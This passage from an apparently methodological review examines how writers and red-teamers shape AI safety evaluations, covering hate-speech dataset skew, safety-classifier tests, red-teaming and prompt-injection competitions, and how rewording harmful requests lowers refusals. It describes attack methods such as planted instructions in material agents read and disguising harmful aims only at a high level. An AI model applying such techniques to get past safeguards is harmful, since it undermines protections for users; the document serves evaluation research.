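All three models trained on the dataset scored 3 to 5 points lower on the reserved writers' pairs than on the whole test set, while the models not trained on it showed no such drop. This suggests a small but consistent effect, though Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible and conclude that the models don't rely too much on individual writing styles. The gap between reserved and other writers must be somewhat larger than the table shows, because the whole test set includes the reserved writers' pairs.

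The models without the training are an imperfect check on difficulty. A pair entered the test set only if the model in use at the time, first BERT and later RoBERTa, had labeled it incorrectly. This pushed these two models' scores down to the 33% expected from guessing or below. Scores this low may not reveal differences in difficulty.

Shared cues remained in this dataset too. In the second and third rounds, a RoBERTa model trained and tested on hypotheses alone scored within three points of one that was also given the premises.

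### Hate speech from a handful of users

Hate-speech classifiers are a closer parallel to safety testing because they do much the same job as the filters that screen chatbot prompts. Here the classifier is the model under test, and the writers are social-media users who posted for their own reasons.

One of the most widely used datasets is a collection of about 16,000 tweets, labeled "sexist", "racist" or "neither", that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, recovered 14,949 of the tweets, written by 1,590 users. One user had written 96% of the racist tweets, and another 44% of the sexist ones. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, traced 99% of the racist tweets to one account and more than 70% of the sexist ones to two. The counts may differ because some tweets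 had disappeared from Twitter before Arango and colleagues collected theirs.

Research on hate speech usually reports F1 too, often in percent. Here it combines precision, the share of flagged tweets that really are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful tweets that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A classifier with 69% precision and 12.5% recall has an F1 of only 21%. Researchers compute F1 for each class and then take the macro-average, which counts every class equally, regardless of how many tweets each contains.

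To show how much the skew could matter, Arango and colleagues imagined a program that classifies tweets only by who wrote them. It labels every tweet from one user "sexist", every tweet from another "racist" and all others "neither". Its F1 would be about 98% on racist tweets, 61% on sexist tweets and 92% on the rest. Arango and colleagues put its overall F1 at 87%, which is consistent with an average weighted by class size, since about 20% of the tweets are sexist and 12% racist. An unweighted average would be about 84%.

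The best published methods at the time, by Badjatiya and colleagues and by Agrawal and Awekar, had reported F1 scores of 93% and 94%. Arango and colleagues found that test data had leaked into training in both. Badjatiya and colleagues had learned numerical representations of words from all the tweets, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar had made three copies of each hateful tweet before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. Arango and colleagues fixed these errors and, in a further experiment, also kept each user's tweets together in one set. The table gives macro-average F1 in percent.

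| Evaluation | Classes | Badjatiya and colleagues' method | Agrawal and Awekar's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally published, reproduced | Three | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Leaks fixed | Three | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No user in both training and test | Two | 43.9 | 34.9 |

The last row merges "sexist" and "racist" into one hateful class, so the difference between it and the row above doesn't show exactly how much separating users lowers F1. The proportion of hateful tweets, which affects F1, also changed. Arango and colleagues chose three partitions by hand, and in two of them hateful tweets made up more than half of the test set, compared with about a third of the full dataset.

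Recall is a fairer comparison because it is calculated only on the hateful tweets and doesn't depend directly on how many other tweets are in the test set. With the leaks fixed but the same users still in both the training and test data, Badjatiya and colleagues' method found 64% of the racist tweets and 48% of the sexist ones. With the users separated, it found 15% of the hateful tweets. Recall for Agrawal and Awekar's method fell from 81% for racist tweets and 77% for sexist ones to 3.5% for hateful tweets. The test with separated users merged the two classes, which should have raised recall if anything, since mistaking a racist tweet for a sexist one no longer counted as an error. The drop is therefore real, even though the F1 figures don't give its exact size.

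Separating users changes the topics as well as the writing style. Wiegand and colleagues found that many sexist tweets in the dataset concern women as football commentators, so words such as "football" and "announcer" predicted abuse in it. They trained a classifier on the dataset and applied it to 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. Removing 25 such topic words from the dataset lowered the classifier's F1 from 80.5% to 74.7%.

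The same tweets still show how closely a classifier can track who wrote them. Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, retrieved 9,523 of the tweets and trained BERT to detect hate speech in them. They then trained a simple second model to name each tweet's author from BERT's internal representation of the tweet. Among the ten most frequent authors, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 53% for always naming the most frequent author. Using BERT's representations from before the hate-speech training, accuracy was 84%, so most of the information about authors was already there and the training added a little.

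On comments by 25 Reddit users, the second model named the author correctly 40% of the time, compared with 8% for always guessing the most frequent author. Training on hate speech did not raise the 40% figure. Author identity accounted for 61% of the variation in the classifier's hate-speech scores on Twitter and 22% on Reddit. Some of this variation is legitimate, because even a perfect classifier would give higher scores to authors who post more hate. Meisenbacher and colleagues divided their data at random, so their results show that a classifier could use authorship as a shortcut, but they don't measure how much accuracy it would lose on new authors.

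### Limiting each writer's contribution

One remedy for a dataset dominated by a few writers is to cap the number of items from each. Wiegand and colleagues proposed this for abusive language, and Arango and colleagues tried it. They kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class, which left 5,576 tweets. A few users still dominated the hateful class, so Arango and colleagues added hateful tweets from another dataset under the same cap. This brought the total to 7,006 tweets, less than half the original number. With no user in both the training and test sets, the two methods now reached macro-average F1 scores of 78.4% and 75.8%.

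Users in the two parts of this collection still came from the same two datasets. SemEval 2019, a separate set of 9,000 tweets about immigrants and women, 42% of them hateful, was a harder test. The table compares both methods on SemEval after training on the original tweets and after training on the capped and enlarged collection.

| | Badjatiya: original | Badjatiya: capped | Agrawal: original | Agrawal: capped |
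|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, hateful tweets | 21.1 | 52.8 | 21.6 | 62.3 |
| F1, other tweets | 73.9 | 50.4 | 72.9 | 45.9 |
| Macro-average F1 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| Tweets classified correctly (%) | 60.8 | 51.7 | 59.7 | 55.5 |

F1 on hateful tweets more than doubled for both methods, which Arango and colleagues take as evidence that the distribution of users matters. But much of the gain came from flagging far more tweets. Agrawal and Awekar's method, for example, flagged 6.5% of the harmless tweets before retraining and 67.5% after. A program that called every SemEval tweet hateful would reach an F1 of 59% on the hateful class, higher than one retrained method's score and only slightly lower than the other's.

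The macro-average, which also counts mistakes on harmless tweets, rose by a modest 4 and 7 points. The cap may not explain all of the improvement, because the added tweets also introduced new topics and raised the share of hateful examples in training from 32% to 42%. A comparison with a collection of the same size and mix but no cap would have isolated the cap's effect.

Both caps and held-out-writer splits need a record of who wrote what, and many datasets don't provide one. SemEval's organisers declined to share user information with Arango and colleagues, citing privacy law and arguing that hate-speech detection should focus on language rather than users. An anonymous code for each writer would be enough for either method, though it can still make people easier to identify. Researchers don't always use such records when they exist. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media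 Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) notes that many studies of mental health on social media still divide their data by post, which lets the same user appear in both the training and test sets.

### Trained safety classifiers

Developers often place a trained classifier in front of a chatbot to catch harmful requests and attacks. Recent tests of these classifiers tend to hold out whole datasets rather than individual writers. The most detailed test, in Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), used 18 datasets with a total of 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts. The classifiers were linear probes, simple models that read a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. Fomin trained them on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

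The main measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. For a probe on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 when every dataset appeared in both the training and test data, and 0.912 when the test dataset was absent from training. For probes on four language models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

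One reason for the gap may be that classifiers learn to recognise the dataset a prompt came from, much like the two-user rule for hate speech. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset is enough to label the prompt. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was 12.5 points on five datasets that mix both kinds of prompt. Fomin also identified 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets. Disabling them changed AUC by only 0.1 points, and he does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard techniques for helping a model cope with new kinds of data didn't close the gap.

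Accuracy fell by 25 points on one dataset and by about one point on another. The datasets differ in format and type of attack as well as in who wrote them. Some consist of blunt harmful requests, and others hide instructions in emails or in the output of software tools. The figures therefore measure how much accuracy a classifier loses on prompts from a new source, but how much of that loss is due to the writers is unknown.

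*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses a similar design. It trains jailbreak detectors on four public sources and tests them on five others. About 97% of the test prompts are jailbreaks, meaning attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so a detector that flagged everything would score very well. A high score would therefore be little evidence that a detector avoids false alarms.

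Changing the source of the training data doesn't always matter. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a detector trained on plain harmful requests and tested on six kinds of attack absent from its training. Replacing the training requests from one public collection, AdvBench, with those from another, HarmBench, raised the average AUC slightly on all three models tested. The increase was less than 0.003 on two of them, and on the third the AUC rose from 0.971 to 0.985. However, both collections contain the same sort of undisguised request, and the attacks in the test stayed the same. The result shows that this detector doesn't depend much on who wrote its training requests, but it doesn't show how well the detector would handle attacks by new people.

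Data exist for a proper held-out-writer test of safety classifiers. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) presents about 208,000 attacks from a public competition in which teams tried to trick an email assistant into sending a message its user hadn't asked for. Teams typically revised an attack many times. Teams that eventually beat a text classifier had made 89 earlier attempts on average, and those that beat a language model used as the detector had made 506. Many submissions are therefore probably near-duplicates that add almost no new information.

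A random split would put one version of an attack in training and a slightly edited version in the test. *LLMail-Inject* recommends splitting the data by team and by competition phase to reduce this overlap. A developer could train the same detector once on a team split and once on a random split of equal size, and the difference in test performance would show how much the detector relied on particular teams' habits and repeated attacks.

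A small difference would suggest only that the detector works on new writers who resemble the old ones. Every team in the competition pursued much the same goal under the same rules, so a detector could learn patterns common to all their attacks and fail on attacks with another purpose. A fixed collection also doesn't test a detector against people who study its responses and adapt, a limit Fomin acknowledges in his own method.

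If AILuminate's practice prompts were labeled by supplier, a developer could use them for a smaller test. The developer would train a filter on prompts from two of the three suppliers and test it on prompts from the third, repeating this until each supplier had been left out once. Three results are too few to support broad conclusions about suppliers in general, but a large drop in the filter's performance in any of them would be a clear warning.

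### Models with unknown training data

The procedure depends on controlling a model's training data. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) tests detectors on datasets absent from training, but it separates new datasets from familiar ones only for the detectors its researchers trained themselves. They could not tell which datasets were new to ready-made detectors. The same uncertainty applies to a general-purpose chatbot, whose training data may or may not include a public test or earlier work by the test's writers.

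Testers can compare a model's score on published items with its score on newly written ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this with ten ready-made safety classifiers and 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 points.

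Young suggests that some classifiers had trained on the public prompts. That is possible, but many of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as business or research tasks, which could make them harder for any classifier. The new set also had a much higher share of harmful prompts. In the notation of the split procedure, the gap combines R − F and F − H, and nobody can calculate F without access to the training data.

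A version of Geva and colleagues' control is still possible for a model whose weights are public. A tester could train one copy on a small share of a writer's items and a second copy on the same number of items by other people, then test both on the rest of the writer's items. If the first copy does better, the writer has habits that a model can learn and that the original model had not fully learned. If the two do equally well, the writer may have no useful habits, or the original model may already have learned them.

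## How red-teamers and their instructions shape the attacks

Red-teamers usually write an attack while watching how the model responds, so the outcome depends on their persistence and skill as well as their wording and topics. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) kept an early record of who wrote each attack in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Between November 2021 and June 2022, they collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models from 324 crowdworkers in the United States.

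### Prolific and skilled attackers

Each worker tried to get an AI assistant to say something harmful in conversation, on any topic the worker chose. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a sentence template and changed only the words in its two blanks.

A few prolific people can pull an attack success rate away from what a typical person would achieve. If person i makes nᵢ attacks and succeeds in a share pᵢ of them, the overall rate is

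Σ nᵢpᵢ / Σ nᵢ

so each person counts in proportion to output. In an invented example, 50 people make 80% of the attacks and succeed 20% of the time, while 250 others succeed 40% of the time. The overall rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%, but the average person succeeds in about 37% of attempts.

The workers also differed in skill. Ganguli and colleagues estimated this with a mixed model, a regression that gives each worker an individual offset:

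attack score = effect of the assistant + worker's offset + effects of intent and platform + chance

The attack score was either the worker's own rating of the attack, from 0 to 4, or the lowest harmlessness score that an automated judge gave to any of the assistant's replies. Intent was the same judge's score for the worker's short description of the plan, and platform was the website that recruited the worker. Some workers were particularly effective.

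The study's main aim was to compare safety methods. An assistant prompted with examples of good behaviour was no harder to attack than a plain language model. An assistant that drafted 16 replies and kept those the judge scored as least harmful was the hardest to attack. An assistant trained with human feedback was harder to attack at larger sizes, at least by the judge's scores. In an appendix, Ganguli and colleagues report that these results held after they controlled for the most prolific workers and for each worker's effectiveness.

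This suggests that a lopsided crowd doesn't necessarily produce a misleading comparison. Random assignment probably helped, because it kept skilled or prolific workers from concentrating their attacks on one assistant.

However, the regression can't rule out every influence of the writers. A worker's offset shifts all the assistants' scores by the same amount, so it can't represent a model-by-writer interaction, in which a worker does well against one assistant and badly against another. The appendix shows that differences in general skill didn't distort the comparison, but another crowd might still have reached a different result.

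The crowd workers also helped train two of the kinds of assistant they tested. The draft-choosing and feedback-trained assistants both relied on the automated judge, which was trained on the workers' roughly 17,700 attacks on the largest prompted assistant. Some workers probably contributed to both training and testing, so part of these assistants' advantage could come from familiarity with particular writers. The published data include an anonymous code for each worker, which would let researchers split the data so that no worker appears in both training and testing.

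None of the 38,961 attacks targeted the models' ability to write code, although the training data included code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. Ganguli and colleagues had collected the data anonymously, so they could not examine whether the workers' backgrounds influenced what they tried. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey, 82% were white and 64% had a degree.

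### Skill in public competitions

A few people also have a large influence in recent public contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition in which 464 people tried to misdirect AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Successful attacks on two models rose sharply around the time participants discovered such reusable attacks.

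Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the differences to the models. Most models faced 130 to 160 different people, and the success rate against a model had no clear link to how many people attacked it. But each model faced only about a third of the participants, who could switch models freely, so some models may have drawn more skilled attackers. The organisers reduced that risk by hiding the models' names.

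In a follow-up experiment, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition and ran them on all 13 models, leaving out some for models that can't process images. Claude Opus 4.5 still had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, but its rate of 45% was now lower than Qwen3 VL 235B's 53% and Nova 1 Premier's 51%.

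The change may be partly due to how Dziemian and colleagues chose the attacks. They kept at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and most came from successes against less robust models. Still, a model's place near the bottom of such a ranking seems to depend on which attacks it faces.

Differences in skill show most clearly against strong defences. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in September 2025 with 11 challenges. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98% of them solved the introductory challenge, but only 34% solved the last one. Replacing one participant with another would therefore rarely have changed the result on the first challenge, but often would have on the last. Some players may have run out of time or interest, so skill may not explain the whole difference.

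Some organisers recruit red-teamers for their skill. For the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic asked applicants about their experience of getting around models' safeguards. Claude 3 Opus graded their answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted those with the highest scores. It invited 405 people in all. Such a group tests a defence harder than a random crowd would, but readers could infer little about ordinary users from the group's success rate.

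None of these exercises compared experts with lay people on the same task, so they show that skill varies widely but don't measure how much expertise adds.

### Attackers' backgrounds

People from different backgrounds may look for different harms, or they may differ in how often they succeed when looking for the same harm. The evidence that they find different harms is much stronger.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with one of Google's models, following instructions that software generated for each conversation. Some instructions told the red-teamer to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and their success rate did not differ significantly from that of the other red-teamers.

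Judges who belonged to the targeted group found a violation in 50% of the hate-speech conversations, compared with 41% for other judges. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. When attackers judge their own results, a difference like the one for hate speech could easily be mistaken for a difference in attacking skill.

The instructions in *STAR* specified the target and the kind of harm, which left much less room for personal experience to matter. Experience may matter more when people decide for themselves what to look for. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, where many people regard such graduates as inferior. The participants used their own experience of discrimination to work out how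 to expose this bias in language models. Kim and colleagues argue that outsiders may overlook the bias because university rank looks like a fair measure of merit. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether outsiders would have succeeded less often.

The largest comparison across regions concerns text-to-image models. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes an online contest that invited anyone to submit prompts that produced harmful images. It reports that nobody in Africa submitted a prompt in the first round, although some people there had visited the website. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) then used the same submission form with students at four universities, one each in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab.

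| | Adversarial Nibbler | Ghana | Nigeria | Karnataka | Punjab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted prompts | 104 | 81 | 183 | 140 | 120 |
| Different prompts | 2,396 | 4,977 | 4,805 | 5,547 | 5,286 |
| Prompts with a culturally specific term | 74% | 56% | 71% | 55% | 50% |

The figure of 140 people for Karnataka is a minimum, because 58% of the records there have no identifier.

Only 83 prompts appeared in both the students' collection and the online one. Nigerian students submitted more hate and harassment than the others, much of it aimed at race or ethnicity. Students in both Indian states targeted religion more often. Some participants reported harms that the form's categories did not cover, such as an image of people wearing sandals in a temple. The prompts from each of the four groups contained 25 to 55 languages, compared with 21 in *Adversarial Nibbler*. According to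 *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), most red-teaming datasets for language models rely on English prompts.

Unexpectedly, the online contest had the highest share of prompts with culturally specific terms, as the last row of the table shows. Many of its references were to art, whereas the students' references covered a wider range, including food, places and rituals. One participant also wrote most of a large block of online prompts that were unlike anything in the students' collection. One unusually active person can therefore make a dataset look distinctive for reasons unrelated to where its writers live.

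Rastogi and colleagues changed the training and supervision as well as the region. The online participants worked without supervision, while the students attended workshops that encouraged them to use local symbols and metaphors, and researchers gave the students' supervisors weekly feedback on the prompts. Some of the contrast with the online contest must come from this coaching. Differences among the four universities are better evidence of regional influence, although pay also varied. The Indian students received a fixed sum and had weekly quotas, while the Ghanaian and Nigerian students earned money for each prompt.

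The participants were also the first to judge their own images. Some participants in Nigeria flagged a picture of a cat's eye because of an association between cats and witchcraft, which a judge from elsewhere would probably have missed. So part of the apparent difference between writers is a difference in what they consider harmful.

None of this shows that the students succeeded more often. The collections contain only prompts that people submitted as successes, so they can't yield a success rate. Rastogi and colleagues did test whether prompts that mix English with another language get past safety filters more easily, by running the prompts and their English translations through two filters. ShieldGemma flagged 2.13% of the prompts only in their English translation, which is 39% of all the prompts it flagged in English. Rastogi and colleagues conclude from such cases that mixing languages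 can get prompts past filters.

But ShieldGemma also flagged 1.57% of the prompts only in the mixed version. In total, it flagged 5.5% of the English prompts and 4.9% of the mixed ones. Perspective API, the other filter, flagged 20.9% and 20.6%. Mixing languages changed the verdict on many individual prompts but lowered the overall detection rate only slightly.

### Topics and the instructions behind them

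Weidinger and colleagues compared the topics of their conversations with those in three other collections: Ganguli and colleagues' data, conversations from a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and real conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each collection, sorted them by similarity into 20 clusters, and named the clusters by hand. The table shows the percentage of each collection that fell into some of these clusters.

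| Cluster | Ganguli and colleagues | DEF CON | Weidinger and colleagues | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Creative writing, sexually explicit content | 16.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Personal, financial and celebrity data | 3.2 | 12.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Gender and race bias, women | 3.7 | 1.2 | 25.5 | 2.1 |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.7 | 3.8 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
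| Advice and recommendations | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 30.1 |

Weidinger and colleagues named race, gender and medical topics in their instructions, and these topics dominate their column. Ganguli and colleagues let their crowdworkers choose, and the crowdworkers tended to choose malicious acts. Open instructions didn't produce more even coverage. None of the three exercises came close to matching the mix of problems that users flagged.

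The comparison can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the people, who also differed between exercises. The models differed too, and the sorting took their replies into account. For example, if a model refuses often, more of its conversations will end up in a cluster of refusals, whatever the attackers ask.

A different mix of topics can change which model looks safer. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* gives each model's attack success rate on 224 Korean prompts, broken down by five kinds of harm. With extended reasoning switched on, the overall rate was 33.9% for A.X K2 and 40.6% for GLM-5.1.

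| Kind of harm | Prompts | A.X K2 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, malicious use | 115 | 45.2% | 38.3% |
| Unfair representation, information and safety violations, misinformation | 109 | 22.0% | 43.1% |

If w is the share of prompts about harmful content and malicious use, the two models tie when

w × (45.2 − 38.3) = (1 − w) × (43.1 − 22.0)

which gives w ≈ 0.75. In the actual test this share is 51%, and A.X K2 comes out ahead. A crowd that devoted more than three quarters of its prompts to these topics, at the same level of difficulty, would have put GLM-5.1 ahead. GLM-5.1's advantage there amounts to only eight prompts out of 115, so it could be due to chance.

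These results also give some reason to doubt the suspicion that a developer's prompts will favour its own model. Qwen3.5, a competitor's model, did best in this mode, with a rate of 21.0%.

### An experiment on instructions

To study the instructions, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 used automated attackers. They identified 13 dimensions along which the instructions varied.

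| Dimension | Range |
|---|---|
| Domain | Any harmful behaviour, or a single area such as medicine |
| Length | One line to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, or complete worked attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, or detailed categories with criteria |
| Expertise | No requirement, or licensed professionals |
| Target | A simple chat interface, or deployed agents |
| Rules of conduct | A list of forbidden actions, or an order to disregard ethics |
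| Role | Writing prompts only, or separate writing, judging and reporting roles |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no verdict afterwards, or a score that guides the next attempt |
| Format | Free-form reports, or a fixed template |
| Resources | Thirty minutes to two weeks |
| Timing | Everybody at once, or unattended runs |
| Incentives | Pay and prizes, or an appeal to AI safety |

Two exercises that test the same system for the same harm may use instructions that have almost nothing in common. Instructions for people often list what not to do, while those for automated attackers usually assign a role and may state that no ethical limits apply.

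For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five instruction texts from real exercises with human participants, including Ganguli and colleagues' study. A language model rewrote each text for three domains of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of specificity. The least specific versions named only the domain, such as physical harm. The middle level named a subdomain, such as loss of life, and the most specific added one particular harm. This produced 45 sets of instructions (5 × 3 × 3).

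The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them against five target models, for a total of 22,500. Feffer and colleagues removed failed responses, which left 20,812 attacks. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each response on a ten-point scale, and an attack counted as successful if the response scored 6 or more.

Specificity had a modest effect that differed between domains. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

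| Domain of harm | Domain only | Subdomain | Particular harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| Physical | 14.6 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Psychological | 20.7 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| All three | 18.3 | 16.1 | 17.3 |

For autonomy and physical harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more precise. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm makes well-guarded models refuse, and that a narrow target leaves an attacker fewer options. For psychological harm, attacks succeeded most often when the instructions were most precise.

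The effect also varied by model. On autonomy harms, the success rate against Mistral-Small fell from 26.6% with the broadest instructions to 21.4% with the most precise, while the rate against the older Mistral-7B-v0.1 fell from 23.8% to 9.7%. The gap between the two models grew from 2.8 points to 11.7. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had the lower rate in both cases, but the two models would look about equally safe only with the broadest instructions.

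Instruction length had the clearest statistical effect. Attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions, 14.9% with medium ones and 19.2% with long ones. In a regression that controlled for the other features, short instructions did better than long ones, and medium ones still did worst. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions may leave the attacking model free to draw on its training and long ones may give it plenty of material, while medium ones constrain it without helping much.

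Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without them) and less often when they included explicit definitions (15.1%, compared with 18.7%). The evidence on definitions is the weakest of the four results, with a p-value of 0.042 in the main test. Feffer and colleagues think an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition may remind it of limits and lead it to refuse.

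### Instructions and target models compared

To compare the influence of different choices, Feffer and colleagues estimated the variance in the log-odds of success between target models, between domains of harm and between the five original texts. The log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of success. The square root of each variance is a standard deviation, the size of a typical difference from the average. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how a shift of one standard deviation would change a success rate of 17%, which is close to the overall rate.

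| Source | Variance | Standard deviation | Change in odds | 17% becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.074 | 0.273 | × 1.31 | 21% |
| Domain of harm | 0.046 | 0.214 | × 1.24 | 20% |
| Original text | 0.021 | 0.144 | × 1.16 | 19% |

The figure for the original text, 0.021, understates the text's full influence. Whether a text contains examples or definitions never changes between its rewritten versions, so the regression attributes part of the text's effect to those two features, and 0.021 measures only the rest.

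The four features of the instructions explain about 6% of the variation in outcomes. Adding the target model, domain and original text raises this to about 10%, so most of the variation has other sources. Knowing the instructions and the target helps predict the average outcome over many attacks, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular attack will succeed.

The gap between the domain's influence and the target model's depends on which models Feffer and colleagues tested. All five have publicly available weights, and three come from one developer, Mistral. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the odds of success against the weakest model were about 18 times those against the strongest. This ratio compares extremes, and the tasks differed between the two studies, but it suggests that the target model would matter more in a wider selection. The effect of instructions might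 not shrink in absolute terms, but it would look smaller beside the differences between models.

Feffer and colleagues also simulated the attackers, by giving a language model instructions written for people. Instructions do influence human writers, as the sample items in older question-answering datasets did. But people get tired, respond to pay and bring their own experience, so they can't be assumed to respond to the length of instructions or the definitions in them in the same way as GLM-4.7-Flash.

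A single judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored all the responses. If it was stricter about physical harm than about psychological harm, that difference would appear in the results as an effect of the domain.

The findings on length, examples and definitions are weaker than those on specificity for another reason. Feffer and colleagues assigned the domain and the level of specificity, but the other three features came with the original texts or emerged in the rewriting. Comparing instructions with and without examples therefore means comparing five texts that also differ in tone, layout and rules. Collecting more attacks would not help, because there would still be only five texts. A better test would compare otherwise identical texts with and without examples.

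Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a proprietary frontier model, once as the attacker and once as a target, and found the same main patterns. The results are therefore less likely to be specific to GLM-4.7-Flash, although the instructions still came from the same five texts.

They recommend disclosing the instructions alongside any reported attack success rate. If publishing the full instructions could help attackers, describing them along the 13 dimensions would at least let readers judge whether two exercises are comparable.

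## Wording that models recognise as harmful or as a test

Red-teamers who follow the same instructions can produce similar attacks, and people who write a fixed test can also share a style. If nearly all the harmful requests in a test sound criminal, a model may refuse because of the wording rather than the harmful aim. It may also recognise the style as typical of a test and respond differently than it would to an ordinary user.

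### Criminal wording in AdvBench and HarmBench

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited two of the most widely used collections of harmful requests. They looked for the most common words and phrases in the 520 requests in AdvBench and the 200 in HarmBench's "standard" category. Common phrases included "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". Others, such as "step-by-step instructions", sound harmless on their own, but in a request about crime they show that the user wants usable directions.

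Golchin and Wetter argue that even unskilled criminals rarely describe their plans so openly. They didn't compare the tests with a sample of real misuse, so this claim rests on their judgement. Blunt requests have a place in a safety test, and AILuminate deliberately includes an imagined user who asks outright for hazardous material. But a test that contains little else is weak evidence of how a model responds to users who word their requests more carefully.

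Golchin and Wetter also measured how similar the requests are to one another. They used a small language model to turn each request into a vector (a list of numbers), then computed the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Over 45% of AdvBench's requests had a near-duplicate at a similarity of 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was far more varied, with about 84% of its requests unique at 0.85, compared with 96.5% of a matching GSM8K sample.

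The 11% figure makes AdvBench look narrower than it is. A request counts as unique only if no other request resembles it, so a group of ten similar requests adds nothing to the count. For their own experiments, Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group at a threshold of 0.9, which left 207 of the 520. The repetition still distorts the score, because a model that has learned to refuse one common request is credited for refusing each similar version of it.

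### Where the requests came from

AdvBench's style comes from a few researchers and one language model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the collection, explains that the researchers wrote 50 harmful requests themselves. They then repeatedly showed an "uncensored" version of the language model Vicuna five of these requests, chosen at random each time, and asked it for ten new ones. A phrase that appeared in several of the 50 originals could therefore spread through the whole collection, much as crowdworkers picked up "how long" from the sample questions in their instructions. This would help explain the near-duplicates, though only a comparison of the originals with the final list could confirm it.

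In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to summarise the usage policies of four AI companies. Several of the researchers then wrote HarmBench's requests, which violated laws or widely held norms. They modelled the standard category on AdvBench and on a dataset from a 2023 red-teaming competition, so those requests are not independent of AdvBench. HarmBench's other 310 items, which Golchin and Wetter did not audit, include requests for copyrighted text and requests that refer to an accompanying document or image.

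StrongREJECT, another common safety test, takes 25 of its 313 requests directly from AdvBench. The three tests are therefore not independent, and some of the agreement between their results may come from their common source.

### Refusing the words or the aim

When Golchin and Wetter removed the alarming wording from safety tests but kept the harmful aim, refusals fell sharply in every model they tested. They conclude that the original tests mostly measure how models react to alarming words, and so overestimate the models' safety.

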